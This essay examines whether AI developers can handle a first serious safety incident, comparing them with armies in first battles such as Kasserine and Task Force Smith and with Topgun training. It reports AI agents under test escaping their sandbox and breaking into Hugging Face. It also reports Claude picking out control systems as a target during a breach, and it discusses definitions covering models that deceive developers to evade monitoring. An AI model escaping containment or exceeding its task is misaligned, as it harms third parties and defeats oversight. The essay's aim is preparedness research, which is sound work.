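# Whether AI organizations can respond well to their first serious safety incident

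## What a serious safety incident is, and the argument from first battles

An AI developer is a company that trains and runs its own frontier AI models, the most capable models of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are examples. California's AI safety law, *SB 53* (2025), uses a more precise threshold and covers anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies prepare for the possibility that one of their systems will cause serious harm that nobody intended. They write response plans, hold drills and pay people to attack their systems. It is hard to know whether these preparations will work the first time the companies need them, because such emergencies have seldom happened.

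Armies have had the same problem for much longer. An army trains in peacetime against an imagined enemy, then meets a real one in its first battle, the first significant engagement of a new war. *America's First Battles, 1775-1965*, edited by Heller and Stofft, collects eleven essays on how the US Army made that transition in nine wars. The claim that matters for AI is that armies often do badly in their first battles, however carefully they prepared. Soldiers have taken the idea seriously too. After Vietnam, people at the Pentagon talked about winning America's next "First Battle", according to the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Military's 5 Worst Defeats Ever*.

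AI developers had something like a first battle in July 2026, when AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### What counts as a serious safety incident

The systems in that break-in were agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps that they choose themselves. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agents from affecting anything outside it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's sandboxes are virtual computers in the cloud that limit what code a model can run, and for some tasks staff also switch off internet access. The isolation was incomplete by design, since OpenAI let agents fetch software packages from an internal service.

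A serious safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm that its developer did not intend and must act to stop. Several other kinds of trouble can be mistaken for one.

An outage makes a service unavailable. It can be very expensive, but engineers only have to get the system running again, not stop it from doing something. An outage can still be the first visible sign of an incident, as it was at OpenAI in early July 2026, when heavy agent activity knocked out the internal package service.

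An ordinary software fault is a system failing to do its job. The European Commission (2025), in draft guidance on the EU's AI Act, describes a malfunction as a function that does not perform as intended, or a system that falls short of the performance its provider has documented. A chatbot that adds up a column wrongly fits that description, but the error is not an emergency. The Commission warns against treating malfunctions and incidents as strictly separate, which seems right, since a fault with grave enough consequences becomes an incident. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 were accidents involving no attacker.

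Misuse by a customer is harder to separate, because it can meet every part of the definition. The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes how a Chinese state hacking group, GTG-1002, used Anthropic's Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. It also describes an attacker who used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. The harm was grave, and neither developer wanted it. But a person supplied the harmful aim, unlike in the incidents that matter most here, and the developer can respond by cutting that person off. The distinction is not always clear. According to the same essay, during a breach of a Mexican water utility, Claude identified the systems that control physical equipment as a target, although the attackers had shown no interest in them beforehand.

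A near miss is an event that could have ended in grave harm but passed without anyone having to stop a system in motion. On 26 September 1983, as The Independent (2025) retells it, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw five American missiles on an early-warning screen and did not report them to his superiors because he distrusted the computer. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the false alarm. The danger was in how people might have responded, and it ended when Petrov disbelieved the warning. A near miss of this kind tests people's judgement and, afterwards, whether the organization learns, but not whether it can contain a system. When a system has come close to causing grave harm and is still running, the developer faces a serious incident even if nobody has been hurt.

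This definition is wider than most official ones. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* limits "AI incident" to events that cause actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm an "AI hazard". The EU's AI Act reserves "serious incident" for events that lead to outcomes such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (DLA Piper, 2025). California, New York and Illinois share a definition of "critical safety incident" with four categories, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

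Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face break-in arguably fell outside all four categories. Jonathan Snow, of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, likewise told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena raise the good objection that a developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether risk has risen, until somebody has investigated, and the purpose of a report is to start that investigation.

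Other dangerous industries define incidents more broadly. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, found that US rules for nuclear power, aviation and high-risk biology count near misses or early signs of harm as incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of reporting in safety-critical industries, includes among its seven design choices how far a danger must have materialized before anyone has to report it. Ortega proposes that developers write down, before release, the argument that a system poses no national security risk, and then treat anything that weakens a claim in that argument as an incident. This would settle in advance what counts as an incident, but the proposal covers only publicly released systems, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an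 internal prototype.

Legal thresholds are a poor guide for judging how an organization behaves. The Hugging Face break-in did little financial damage and injured nobody. The case for calling it serious is that it came close to something worse, because the agents reached production systems and live credentials at another company, and people had to shut them out. That is a judgement, and some security specialists would disagree.

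### What responding well means

Incident response means detecting, judging, containing, reporting, repairing and learning from an incident. Law has mostly dealt with the reporting. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* says that "reporting is not response" and adds that the United States has no federal plan for a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers who sign it commit to tracking and documenting information that may be relevant to a serious incident, and to taking corrective action as well as reporting.

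Judging and containing incidents have had less attention. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined the extreme case in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. They found no clear thresholds for when such an event should set off an emergency response, and no consistent approach across companies' safety frameworks to escalation (passing a warning to someone with more authority or wider knowledge).

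"Responding well" is too vague to test unless it is defined by questions with factual answers. Most of the measures below build on Arnold and Llerena's list of what the public would need to know about the break-in.

1. Who noticed first: the developer, the victim or some third party. In July it was the victim: Hugging Face found and stopped the attack without outside help, and OpenAI traced it to its own tests only days later, according to KQED.
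2. Time to detect. The clock starts with the first harmful action and stops when somebody able to act understands what is going on. An alert that responders misread does not stop it. Noticing trouble and tracing it to one's own system can also come far apart, and *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* lists the difficulty of attributing AI-driven incidents among the things that set them apart from older emergencies.
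3. Time to contain, from detection until the system can do no further harm. Arnold and Llerena also ask how much effort it took, since a developer that regains control only with great difficulty has learned something about its margin of safety.
4. Whether the developer told the affected parties, and how soon. The legal deadlines concern governments. Under SB 53 a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's limit is 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, under a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. A company whose servers are under attack needs to hear much sooner than that.
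5. Whether the developer halted the work that gave rise to the incident, such as a test or a training run, and what had to be true before it resumed.
6. How full the public account was. When OpenAI published its technical report in August, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, drew attention to what the company still had not disclosed. A long account may describe the agents closely and the people hardly at all. Mission Local reported that the outside investigators whom OpenAI let in had agreed not to examine how effectively the company investigated and fixed the problem.
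7. Whether practice changed. The best evidence is a control that now runs, or a later incident that staff caught sooner. Announced intentions count for less.

There is no agreed standard for how many hours a good response takes. A developer that takes a week to find a well-hidden intrusion may have done better than one that takes a day to find an obvious one, so the times mean little unless we know what the responders could have seen. The measure of openness can also mislead. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information draw more scrutiny than those that keep quiet, so a full account can make a company's response look worse than a silent rival's.

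### The argument in five premises

The comparison with armies depends on the idea of an adversarial crisis, an emergency in which something opposes the response and adapts to it, as an enemy does in war and a flood does not.

1. Organizations that have never faced a real adversarial crisis usually do badly in their first, even when they have prepared.
2. AI developers are such organizations.
3. A serious AI safety incident resembles such a crisis in the respects that matter.
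4. The plans, drills and red teams of AI developers do not supply what experience supplies. (A red team is a group of people assigned to act as the opponent in order to find weaknesses.)

So an AI developer's first response to a serious safety incident will probably be poor.

5. A poor first response may be beyond repair.

So realistic preparation has to come first.

Preparation is realistic when it exposes people and tools to the conditions under which they would fail in a real incident. Notional preparation consists of plans, drills or tests that satisfy a requirement but that nobody has shown to change what people do in an emergency. "Beyond repair" can mean that the harm can't be undone, or that the chance to intervene has passed. Somani and colleagues warn of the second when they write that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects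 the risk.

The words "usually" and "probably" make this a forecast. One good first response would not refute it, and one bad one, such as OpenAI's may turn out to be, would not establish it. The recommendation at the end depends heavily on premise 5. If developers could count on recovering from a bad start, they might reasonably accept a poor first response and focus on learning from it quickly.

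Each premise has its opponents:

- Premise 1: scholars of "high reliability organizations", one side of a debate that *Machine Failing* (2024) takes up in its study of military accidents, hold that good practice lets some organizations run hazardous technology with very few failures.
- Premise 2: anyone who counts GTG-1002 and the attacker in Mexico as real opponents will say that AI developers have already seen combat.
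- Premise 3: the cybersecurity researcher Jake Williams, whom Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, quote, strongly suspected a "control failure" in OpenAI's testing lab, which is closer to an unlocked door than to an enemy.
- Premise 4: AI developers would mostly deny it, and OpenAI, in its technical report on the break-in, describes its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan as something to build on.
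- Premise 5: the military historian James Ellman has traced a series of early American defeats, Pearl Harbor among them, that US forces learned from and then reversed.

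## How armies have done in their first battles

Most of the evidence for premise 1 comes from *America's First Battles*, which Heller and Stofft published in 1986. *Military Unpreparedness and the Complexities of Landpower 1917-2010*, by Crane, Scudieri and colleagues, reports that Gordon Sullivan, a later chief of staff of the US Army, kept Heller and Stofft's book on his desk beside a history of how the French army had prepared for 1940.

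Ten of the book's eleven essays each cover one first battle or short opening campaign, including two from the Second World War. The contributors all examined how the Army had organized and trained its units, as well as its tactical doctrine, or agreed way of fighting. In the last essay, the historian John Shy compares the ten cases and looks for a pattern.

| Engagement | Date | War | Result for the US Army |
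| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long Island | August 1776 | Revolutionary War | Defeat |
| Queenston Heights | October 1812 | War of 1812 | Defeat |
| Palo Alto and Resaca de la Palma | May 1846 | Mexican War | Victory |
| First Bull Run | July 1861 | Civil War | Defeat |
| San Juan Hill and El Caney | July 1898 | Spanish-American War | Victory |
| Cantigny | May 1918 | First World War | Victory |
| Buna | November 1942 to January 1943 | Second World War (Pacific) | Victory |
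| Kasserine Pass | January to February 1943 | Second World War (North Africa) | Defeat |
| Task Force Smith and the 24th Division | July 1950 | Korean War | Defeat |
| Ia Drang | October to November 1965 | Vietnam War | Victory |

Historians can disagree about which battle counts as the first. Crane and colleagues treat Guadalcanal, where fighting began months before Buna, as the first American use of landpower in the Second World War. Some of the troops who lost at Kasserine had already beaten French forces in North Africa in November 1942, so a historian who counted that fighting as the first battle would record a victory. The editors' choice of Kasserine is defensible, since French resistance collapsed within days, but changing one entry in a list of ten makes a noticeable difference to the overall record.

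### The tally, and what Shy blamed

*America's Disastrous First Battles* (Demers, 2009) reports that Shy counts five defeats. Casualties varied widely among the five victories. The 32nd Division sent 10,825 soldiers into the operation at Buna, in New Guinea, of whom 602 died in action, 1,680 were wounded and 7,125 fell sick, according to *The Secret of Future Victories*, by the retired general Gorman (1992). HistoryNet counts 305 Americans killed around Ia Drang in little more than a month, 234 of them within four days.

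The defeats, together with Buna and Ia Drang, make seven engagements out of ten that went badly or involved heavy loss of life. A strict judge would add San Juan Hill and Cantigny, which were also bloody, leaving the two quick victories over Mexico in 1846 as the only clear win.

Crane and colleagues conclude from the book that the Army kept entering its first battles unprepared because of poor training, tight budgets and troop cuts. Shy puts more weight on command and coordination than on the courage or skill of soldiers. At Queenston Heights, for example, the plan called for two simultaneous attacks across the Canadian border, but the commander near Fort George disliked the plan, did not want to serve under a militia officer, and refused to take part. The New York militia, who were supposed to support the main attack, declined to cross the river because they did not think they had to fight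 on foreign soil. Demers writes that the Americans lost even though their force was six times larger.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale at Buna, where a battalion commander asked permission to pull back men who were "neck deep in mud and water". A code clerk at division headquarters wrote down "knee deep", and the division's commander, Edwin Harding, ordered the attack to continue. Gorman also records that umpires at the 1941 Carolina maneuvers, a large Army exercise, had rated a task force from the same division "of the highest order". The Army then took trained men from the division month after month to fill new units, so by the time the division fought, the rating no longer quite applied.

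Some of the causes were decisions made above the level of the commanders in the field. In 1942 President Roosevelt told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that American troops must be fighting the German army by the end of the year. The location and objective of the fighting were secondary.

### Kasserine Pass, 1943

The Americans who went to Tunisia had prepared seriously. The 1st Armored Division had taken part in the 1941 maneuvers in Louisiana and the Carolinas, trained briefly in the American desert, and spent five months in Northern Ireland. Gorman, drawing on Martin Blumenson's chapter in Heller and Stofft, reports that participants thought the time in Ireland had improved cooperation between tanks and artillery but had done too little for cooperation with infantry and aircraft. The 34th Infantry Division, a National Guard formation from the upper Midwest, had started out with stovepipes in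 place of mortars and trucks labeled as tanks. The short fights against the French in November strengthened the tank crews' confidence in their equipment.

The Allied chain of command had problems before the Germans attacked. Lloyd Fredendall led II Corps, the American headquarters in Tunisia. He answered to a British general, Anderson, but regarded the corps as autonomous. The French refused to serve under British command at all. In the rush to reach Tunis before the Germans, the Allies had also broken up their divisions and lent the units to one another. A veteran who had commanded a rifle company in the 18th Infantry told Gorman in 1991 that he had had no idea the regiment was fighting under the 34th Division.

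On 30 January a veteran German division attacked the pass at Faid and overwhelmed about 1,000 French soldiers. American counterattacks over the next two days failed to retake the pass. Orlando Ward, the commander of the 1st Armored Division, then placed forces on two hills to block the roads leading west, with tanks in reserve near the village of Sidi Bou Zid. The hills were too far apart for the forces on them to help each other. Anderson's intelligence staff expected the main attack farther north, so a large part of Ward's division was there, attached to the French.

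On 12 February the garrison of the southern hill received 200 replacements. Some had no weapons, and quite a few had never fired a rifle. The next day trucks delivered bazookas, which are shoulder-fired anti-tank rocket launchers. Nobody on the hill had ever seen one. Colonel Thomas Drake, who commanded the hill, planned to start training with them on the 14th.

The Germans attacked on the morning of the 14th. About 200 armored vehicles came out of Faid in a sandstorm and drove around both hills. An American tank force went out to meet them with 47 tanks and had seven left by mid-afternoon. On the 15th another tank battalion set out to rescue the men on the hills, crossing miles of open plain in neat parallel columns. The German commander, von Arnim, had expected a rescue attempt, and the ambush he had prepared wiped out the battalion. In two days the division lost 98 tanks. The infantry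 units on the hills lost 2,200 men, most of them captured.

Ward did not have the whole division in one place, able to fight as a unit, until 16 February. That night a subordinate headquarters moved to a safer spot behind the town of Sbeitla. Many troops in and around the town saw it leave, concluded that a general evacuation had begun, and fled. The next day Fredendall moved the corps command post and was out of touch with his units for six hours.

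German and Italian troops broke through Kasserine Pass on 20 February, and the American engineers defending part of it stopped functioning as a unit. The defense held farther back. At Sbiba, the US 34th Division, fighting beside a British armored division, turned back German attacks on two successive days. At Thala, the artillery of the US 9th Division arrived after traveling 735 miles in 100 hours, just in time to help a battered British force stop the advance. The Germans withdrew on the 23rd, partly because another British army was closing in on them from Libya.

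About 30,000 Americans fought under II Corps. According to Gorman's figures, about 300 died, 3,000 were wounded and nearly 3,000 went missing, and the corps lost nearly 200 tanks. The Germans lost 200 men killed and 20 tanks.

Command failed first, and people had partly foreseen it. Blumenson blamed the poor air support and the many attacks by friendly aircraft on problems that the 1941 maneuvers had identified but nobody had solved. Other weaknesses were harder to find in an exercise. The Army had practiced with whole divisions under their own commanders, but in Tunisia it fought with parts of divisions under unfamiliar commanders. In maneuvers, umpires decided who had lost. General Omar Bradley thought some troops carried the habit of accepting those rulings to Africa, where they surrendered needlessly.

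The troops shared the blame with their generals. Blumenson describes the soldiers at the pass as nervous, frightened and unwilling to carry out normal tasks, and some of the engineers ran when German patrols only probed their position. Still, the successful defense at Sbiba suggests that inexperienced American units could hold once commanders had concentrated them and given them artillery, although they had British tanks next to them, so it is unclear how much of the success was their own.

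### Task Force Smith, 1950

Task Force Smith is the more famous failure in American military memory and, as evidence for premise 1, the weaker one.

After North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, the US Army rushed in troops from occupation duty in Japan. *Task Force Smith, A Leadership Failure?* (Davies, 1992) recounts their first fight, on 5 July, under Lieutenant Colonel Charles "Brad" Smith. He had about 540 men, from part of a battalion of the 21st Infantry and a battery of the 52nd Field Artillery Battalion. They dug in on high ground north of the town of Osan to delay the North Koreans while the rest of the 24th Infantry Division arrived.

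Smith had prepared an ordinary infantry defense, with riflemen in front, howitzers behind, and telephone wire connecting them. More than thirty Soviet-built T-34 tanks came down the road. The infantry's bazooka rockets did not stop them, the howitzer crews had only a handful of armor-piercing shells, and there were no anti-tank mines. Most of the tanks drove through the position and cut the telephone wire, so Smith had lost contact with the artillery before the main body of North Korean infantry appeared. Bad weather kept American aircraft away. Smith held until the afternoon and then ordered a withdrawal, which became disorderly. More than 150 of his men were dead, wounded or missing.

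The small bazooka's weakness, like the problem with air support at Kasserine, was known but not fixed in time. The Army already had a larger model but had not yet got it to these troops. Many of the Americans also expected the North Koreans to back off once they discovered whom they were fighting, which made the missing weapons seem less urgent.

Writers still disagree about why the force did so badly. The traditional explanation is neglect. From the Green Notebook's *Sweat in Peace* (2022) blames leaders at every level for letting soldiers in Japan grow complacent and failing to prepare them for combat. Davies also looks for the cause in civilian and military leadership after the Second World War. A study titled *Task Force Smith* accepts that the units had many shortcomings but argues that these were not the immediate cause of the failure.

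The historian Hanson (2010), in *Combat Ready?*, goes further and disputes that the army was untrained. The book covers the Eighth Army, the American force in Japan, in the year or so before the war. Hanson concedes real gaps in preparation, including missing and broken equipment, but argues that the usual picture of undisciplined troops fleeing in terror is unfair to the tens of thousands of soldiers who had worked to make themselves ready. StrategyPage's *Book Review* agrees that critics have long done those soldiers a disservice. However, the four regiments Hanson examines do not include the 21st Infantry, which supplied Smith's riflemen, though they do include the 19th, from the same division.

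Hanson's revision supports premise 1, which says that organizations do badly in their first crisis *even when they have prepared*. If he is right, the Eighth Army had worked hard to get ready and still suffered defeats in its first weeks of fighting. Had the army been as soft as legend has it, those defeats would show only that unprepared armies lose.

Osan itself is still weak evidence. Around 540 men with almost nothing that could stop a tank faced a far larger force with many tanks. A veteran battalion on the same hills with the same weapons would probably have lost too, though perhaps in better order.

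### What ten American battles can prove

Ten cases is very few. If every first battle had the same chance of defeat, independent of the others, five defeats in ten would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true chance anywhere from about 19% to about 81%. Even that range overstates the strength of the evidence, because the cases are a poor sample. The army of 1776 and the army of 1965 had little in common as organizations, and two of the ten engagements come from the same war.

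A more serious problem is that the ten case studies cover only first battles, so there is no comparison group. To show that armies did badly because these battles were their first, we would want the same tally for later battles in the same wars. Experienced armies also lose. In late 1950, months into the Korean War and after the successful landing at Inchon, a Chinese counterattack forced American troops into what Crane and colleagues call the largest retreat in US Army history. They attribute it to intelligence failures, underestimating the enemy and too much faith in airpower. According to the same study, the Israeli army struggled in 1973 after its great victory in 1967 because it had come to believe it was infallible while its opponents adapted.

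A defender of premise 1 could reply that these were first battles in a sense, since the Chinese were a new enemy in 1950 and the Arab armies had changed a lot by 1973. Experience of one opponent can indeed be a poor guide to the next. But if a battle against any new or improved opponent counts as a first battle, almost any defeat will fit the premise and no evidence can count against it.

Defeats are also a flawed measure of how new armies perform, because two inexperienced sides can't both lose. At Bull Run in 1861, for example, both armies were new to war, but one still won. Performing badly therefore has to mean something other than losing, such as orders never arriving or units failing to support each other. These failures are a better measure, but the evidence for them is weaker, because historians who already know the result tend to find the mistakes that explain it.

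The American bias is easier to correct, because Crane and colleagues extend Heller and Stofft's work to other countries. France in 1940 is their most striking case, because the French had prepared hard. They had studied the First World War, experimented a good deal, and built some of the best tanks in Europe. But they scattered most of those tanks across the army and trained for slow, centrally controlled battles. When German armor broke through the Ardennes forest, Allied command was paralyzed and many units stood waiting for orders. The country fell in 38 days. The British correctly identified where the Japanese would land in Malaya but still lost Singapore.

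So the pattern isn't unique to American armies. But Crane and colleagues were collecting examples of unpreparedness, so we can't use their cases to estimate how often well-prepared armies do well in their first battles.

The enemy's strength explains most of the result at Osan but very little at Queenston, where the Americans had a six-to-one advantage. Kasserine falls between the two. Gorman accepts that the Americans there were outnumbered and faced a daunting enemy on difficult ground, but he also calls their use of that ground amateurish, with key heights left unguarded and positions that could not support one another. German skill made these mistakes more damaging but did not cause them.

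### The counterexample of 1991

The Gulf War is the hardest case to reconcile with premise 1. American units with little combat experience attacked a large Iraqi army and won decisively within days. In the foreword to Gorman's study, Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, wrote that commanders now placed as much confidence in troops who had never fought as they had placed only in veterans and proven units in earlier wars. He credited realistic training with bringing people to the standard of a combat veteran before their first battle. The Army had by then built centers where units fought mock battles against a skilled opposing force.

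Welch gives little evidence for this. The foreword does not compare units that had trained in this way with units that had not, and Welch ran the institute that published the study. Crane and colleagues also think the war confirmed the value of tough training, but they discuss the war under the heading "Victory Hides Failure". The war exposed serious disparities in training between regular and reserve units, and they describe the problems as systemic.

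The victory has other explanations too. The coalition had months to assemble in Saudi Arabia, which few armies get before a first battle, and its aircraft bombed the Iraqis for more than five weeks before the ground attack. Many of the senior American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, had fought in Vietnam. The inexperience in 1991 was mostly in the lower ranks, which matters less if Shy is right that command is the weak point. The Iraqis were also a weak enemy, so if the enemy's strength excuses the defeat at Osan, the victory in Kuwait should count for somewhat less.

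Even with those caveats, the Gulf War shows that an organization can do very well in its first real test. Cantigny in 1918, which Demers offers as a counterexample, is a more modest case. American commanders there had adjusted their tactics beforehand by studying what their allies and the Germans had already learned, and this seems to have worked.

In 2002, eleven years after the Gulf War, the Army sent soldiers whom Crane and colleagues describe as well trained into Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan. The operation still ran into trouble, which they attribute to poor intelligence, improvised command relationships, and a lack of coordination with the other services. Those reasons would also fit Tunisia in 1943. Training had improved the soldiers much more than it had improved how the organizations worked together.

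### The version that survives

Premise 1 as first stated is too strong. The record does not establish that organizations "usually" do badly in their first adversarial crisis, because the sample is tiny, there is nothing to compare it with, and the opponent decides much of the outcome. The cases do support a narrower claim:

*In a first adversarial crisis, even an organization that has prepared is liable to break down in command and coordination, at points its exercises did not test or had exposed without anyone fixing them. How much damage this does depends heavily on the opponent and on the time available to prepare.*

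Queenston, Buna, Kasserine, Anaconda and France in 1940 all fit this version. The Gulf War limits it but doesn't contradict it, since experienced commanders there had months to prepare. But the evidence consists of case studies chosen largely for their failures, so it justifies moderate confidence at best.

Under the narrower claim, an organization could win its first battle and still have the weakness, if the opponent was too feeble to exploit it. This was true of the Americans who beat the French in November 1942, and they came away more confident.

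## What experience teaches, and whether training can replace it

Premise 4 is that AI developers' plans, drills and red teams do not provide what experience provides. To judge it, we need to know what experience provides and whether any kind of practice has been a good substitute. The best evidence comes from the US military, which from 1968 developed mock combat exercises meant to give people their first battles in peacetime.

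### What people learn in a real crisis

Experience teaches people which warnings matter. The psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters, intensive-care nurses, tank platoon leaders and others who make decisions under time pressure. According to the summary of the research in *US Combat Training, Operational Art, and Strategic Competence* (Watts, 2008), skilled people seldom compare options. They recognize that a situation resembles one they have met before and choose the first response that seems likely to work. A newcomer has no earlier cases to draw on, so important and unimportant signals look much alike.

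The same stock of cases helps people decide quickly on partial information, but only if the new situation really is like an old one. Otherwise, it can mislead them. Watts cites Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that even statisticians made systematic errors when they answered statistical questions by intuition.

Units also come to trust each other by working together, as people learn whose reports to rely on and what another team needs to hear. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) reports that during the Vietnam War, controllers on the US Navy's radar ships worked closely with Navy fighter pilots and knew how and when to pass them information. By contrast, many of the Americans at Kasserine fought under headquarters they barely knew.

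Organizations also learn from experience which tools and links don't work. Operational tests before the Vietnam War predicted that the radar-guided Sparrow missile would hit its target 71% of the time and the heat-seeking Sidewinder 65%. From 1965 to 1968, fewer than 9% of the Sparrows and about 15% of the Sidewinders fired in combat brought down an aircraft. The tests were a pure case of notional preparation. Angevine explains that testers had fired almost all the missiles at high-flying drones that did not maneuver, had artificially strengthened many of the drones' radar returns, and had blamed failures on poor maintenance or badly run tests.

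The last candidate is having suffered the consequences of a wrong decision. People who have been through this plausibly judge differently afterwards, but the evidence is hard to separate from everything else that happens in war. The US 90th Infantry Division trained for two years and then, in its first six weeks in Normandy, lost as many infantrymen as it had started with and one and a half times as many officers. A lieutenant's life expectancy there was two weeks, and five months later, Watts reports, it was ten. William DePuy, who served in the division and later ran the Army's training command, wanted to achieve the same improvement without the deaths.

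Survivors may do better because they have learned, or because the less able are gone. The Defense Science Board's *Training Superiority & Training Surprise* (2001), a report by a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, cites research by H. K. Weiss on fighter pilots in the Second World War and Korea. Novices won fewer than half of their fights in which somebody lost an aircraft, while pilots with five kills had a 95% chance of winning their next such fight. Weiss thought the difference arose because the less able pilots had already been lost.

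Experienced fighter pilots could win more often than novices even if no pilot ever learned anything. Suppose half of all pilots win 95% of their decisive fights, the other half win 5%, and nobody improves. Novices as a group would win half the time, while almost every pilot with five kills would come from the better half and so would win 95% of the time. Real pilots surely differ less than that, but the example shows that survival records alone can't establish learning. Luck can also inflate a pilot's record. According to Aero-News Network, Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that even the 80 victories of Manfred von Richthofen, the Red Baron, might have been chance.

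Better evidence would come from a case in which one force changed its training and a similar force did not.

### The Navy's fighter school

The air war over North Vietnam came close to providing one. The Navy and the Air Force both flew the F-4 Phantom against Soviet-built MiG fighters, and both did worse than they had expected. In the 13 months before the United States halted the bombing in October 1968, Navy Phantoms shot down three MiGs and lost six of their own.

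The Navy asked Captain Frank Ault to find out why. The Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* found that Navy and Air Force pilots had fired almost 600 missiles since 1965, with about one kill for every ten attempts. Ault found no single cause. He made 242 recommendations, including many about how factories built missiles and how crews handled them, and one for a school of air combat.

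The Navy Fighter Weapons School, better known as Topgun, admitted its first class on 3 March 1969, according to CNA's *TOPGUN Turns 50*. Students spent 75 hours in the classroom and 45 in the air, fighting instructors in aircraft similar in size and performance to the MiGs. Graduates then returned to their squadrons to teach the other aviators. By mid-1972, more than 200 aviators had taken the course.

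The Air Force did not change its training in time to affect the war, so it is a rough comparison group. Angevine gives the counts from before and after the bombing halt, and HistoryNet gives the totals for the whole war.

| Period | Navy: MiGs shot down to aircraft lost | Air Force: MiGs shot down to aircraft lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the halt | 9 to 6 (October 1967 to October 1968) | 27 to 24 (October 1967 to March 1968) |
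| January 1972 to January 1973 | 24 to 2 (Phantoms only) | 48 to 24 |
| Whole war | 56 to 12 | 137 to 64 |

The Defense Science Board uses longer periods. It puts the kill ratio at 2 to 1 for both the Navy and the Air Force before 1969. After that, the Navy's rose to 12.5 to 1 while the Air Force's stayed at 2 to 1. The Board calls the war one of the best experiments in warfare ever conducted, though unintentional. Watts credits Topgun with most of a 24-fold improvement, from one MiG shot down for every two Phantoms lost to twelve MiGs for every Phantom lost.

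The 24-fold figure is not a credible measure of the effect of training. Its baseline is nine engagements from a stretch so unusually bad that the Navy ordered the review, so some recovery was likely even without better training. The Defense Science Board's ratios imply a sixfold improvement. HistoryNet's totals imply a smaller one, because they leave the Navy with roughly 31 kills and nine losses before 1972, already better than 3 to 1. HistoryNet gives 25 kills and three losses for 1972, and luck alone would produce a rise that large more than one time in ten.

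The gap between the two services in 1972 is harder to attribute to luck. If the engagements were independent, a difference as large as that between 24 to 2 and 48 to 24 would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. But the services also differed in ways other than Topgun.

One difference between the Navy and the Air Force was their missiles. The Navy's latest Sidewinder scored 23 kills in 50 firings, while the Air Force's new version scored four in 31 attempts, and the Navy's model did not fit Air Force launchers. Training still explains some of this advantage, because Topgun instructors told pilots to avoid the unreliable Sparrow. The Navy made 23 of its 24 kills with Sidewinders, whereas the Air Force made 30 of its 48 with Sparrows.

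The pilots also differed in experience. The Air Force did not require anyone to serve a second tour until everyone had served one, and by June 1968 its fighter pilots' average experience in their type of aircraft had fallen from more than 500 hours to 240. Navy crews returned for several cruises. Part of the apparent effect of training may therefore be due to experience, which weakens Topgun as evidence that training can replace experience.

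The most serious objection is about radar and the enemy's tactics. William Sayers, a former military intelligence analyst, argues in HistoryNet that Navy pilots mostly attacked targets near the coast, where the ships could warn them of MiGs, while Air Force crews flew in from Thailand with little or no radar cover. After the Navy shot down eight MiGs without loss on 10 May 1972, the North Vietnamese went back to ambushing from behind with fast MiG-21s, a tactic that was very hard to use against aircraft coming from the sea. In August the Air Force opened Teaball, a control center that combined intelligence and radar to give crews live warnings. From then on, Air Force Phantoms on combat patrol shot down 15 MiGs and lost one Phantom, although their crews had not been through anything like Topgun.

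Both sides of this dispute rely on much the same finding. *Realistic Training Fades As Key to Future Forces* (2008) describes a reconstruction of 112 engagements that traced 80% of losses to pilots who had lost track of the situation. Around 60% of the aircraft were hit before their pilots knew they were under attack. Watts thinks Topgun helped because it taught pilots to keep track of the situation. Sayers doubts that any amount of training would have made up for the lack of radar warning. They could both be right, since a warning is most useful to a crew that knows what to do with it. Angevine reports that Air Force crews interviewed after the war named training as the most important reason for the Navy's better results.

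Judging by the numbers, Topgun probably helped a good deal, but nobody can say how much.

The case also shows that knowing the right tactics helps little if pilots don't practice them. POGO's *Reforming America's Overhyped Airpower* says that Topgun taught tactics the Air Force's own weapons school had developed a dozen years earlier. Yet from 1954 to 1962 the standard Air Force course included more than 100 ground-attack missions and only six in air combat. To prevent accidents, commanders restricted maneuvering and had crews practice only against aircraft like their own. They saw little wrong with this training because, in the first seven months of 1967, Air Force fighters on air-to-air missions shot down 29 MiGs and lost two. The North Vietnamese changed their tactics that August.

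### Red Flag and the first ten missions

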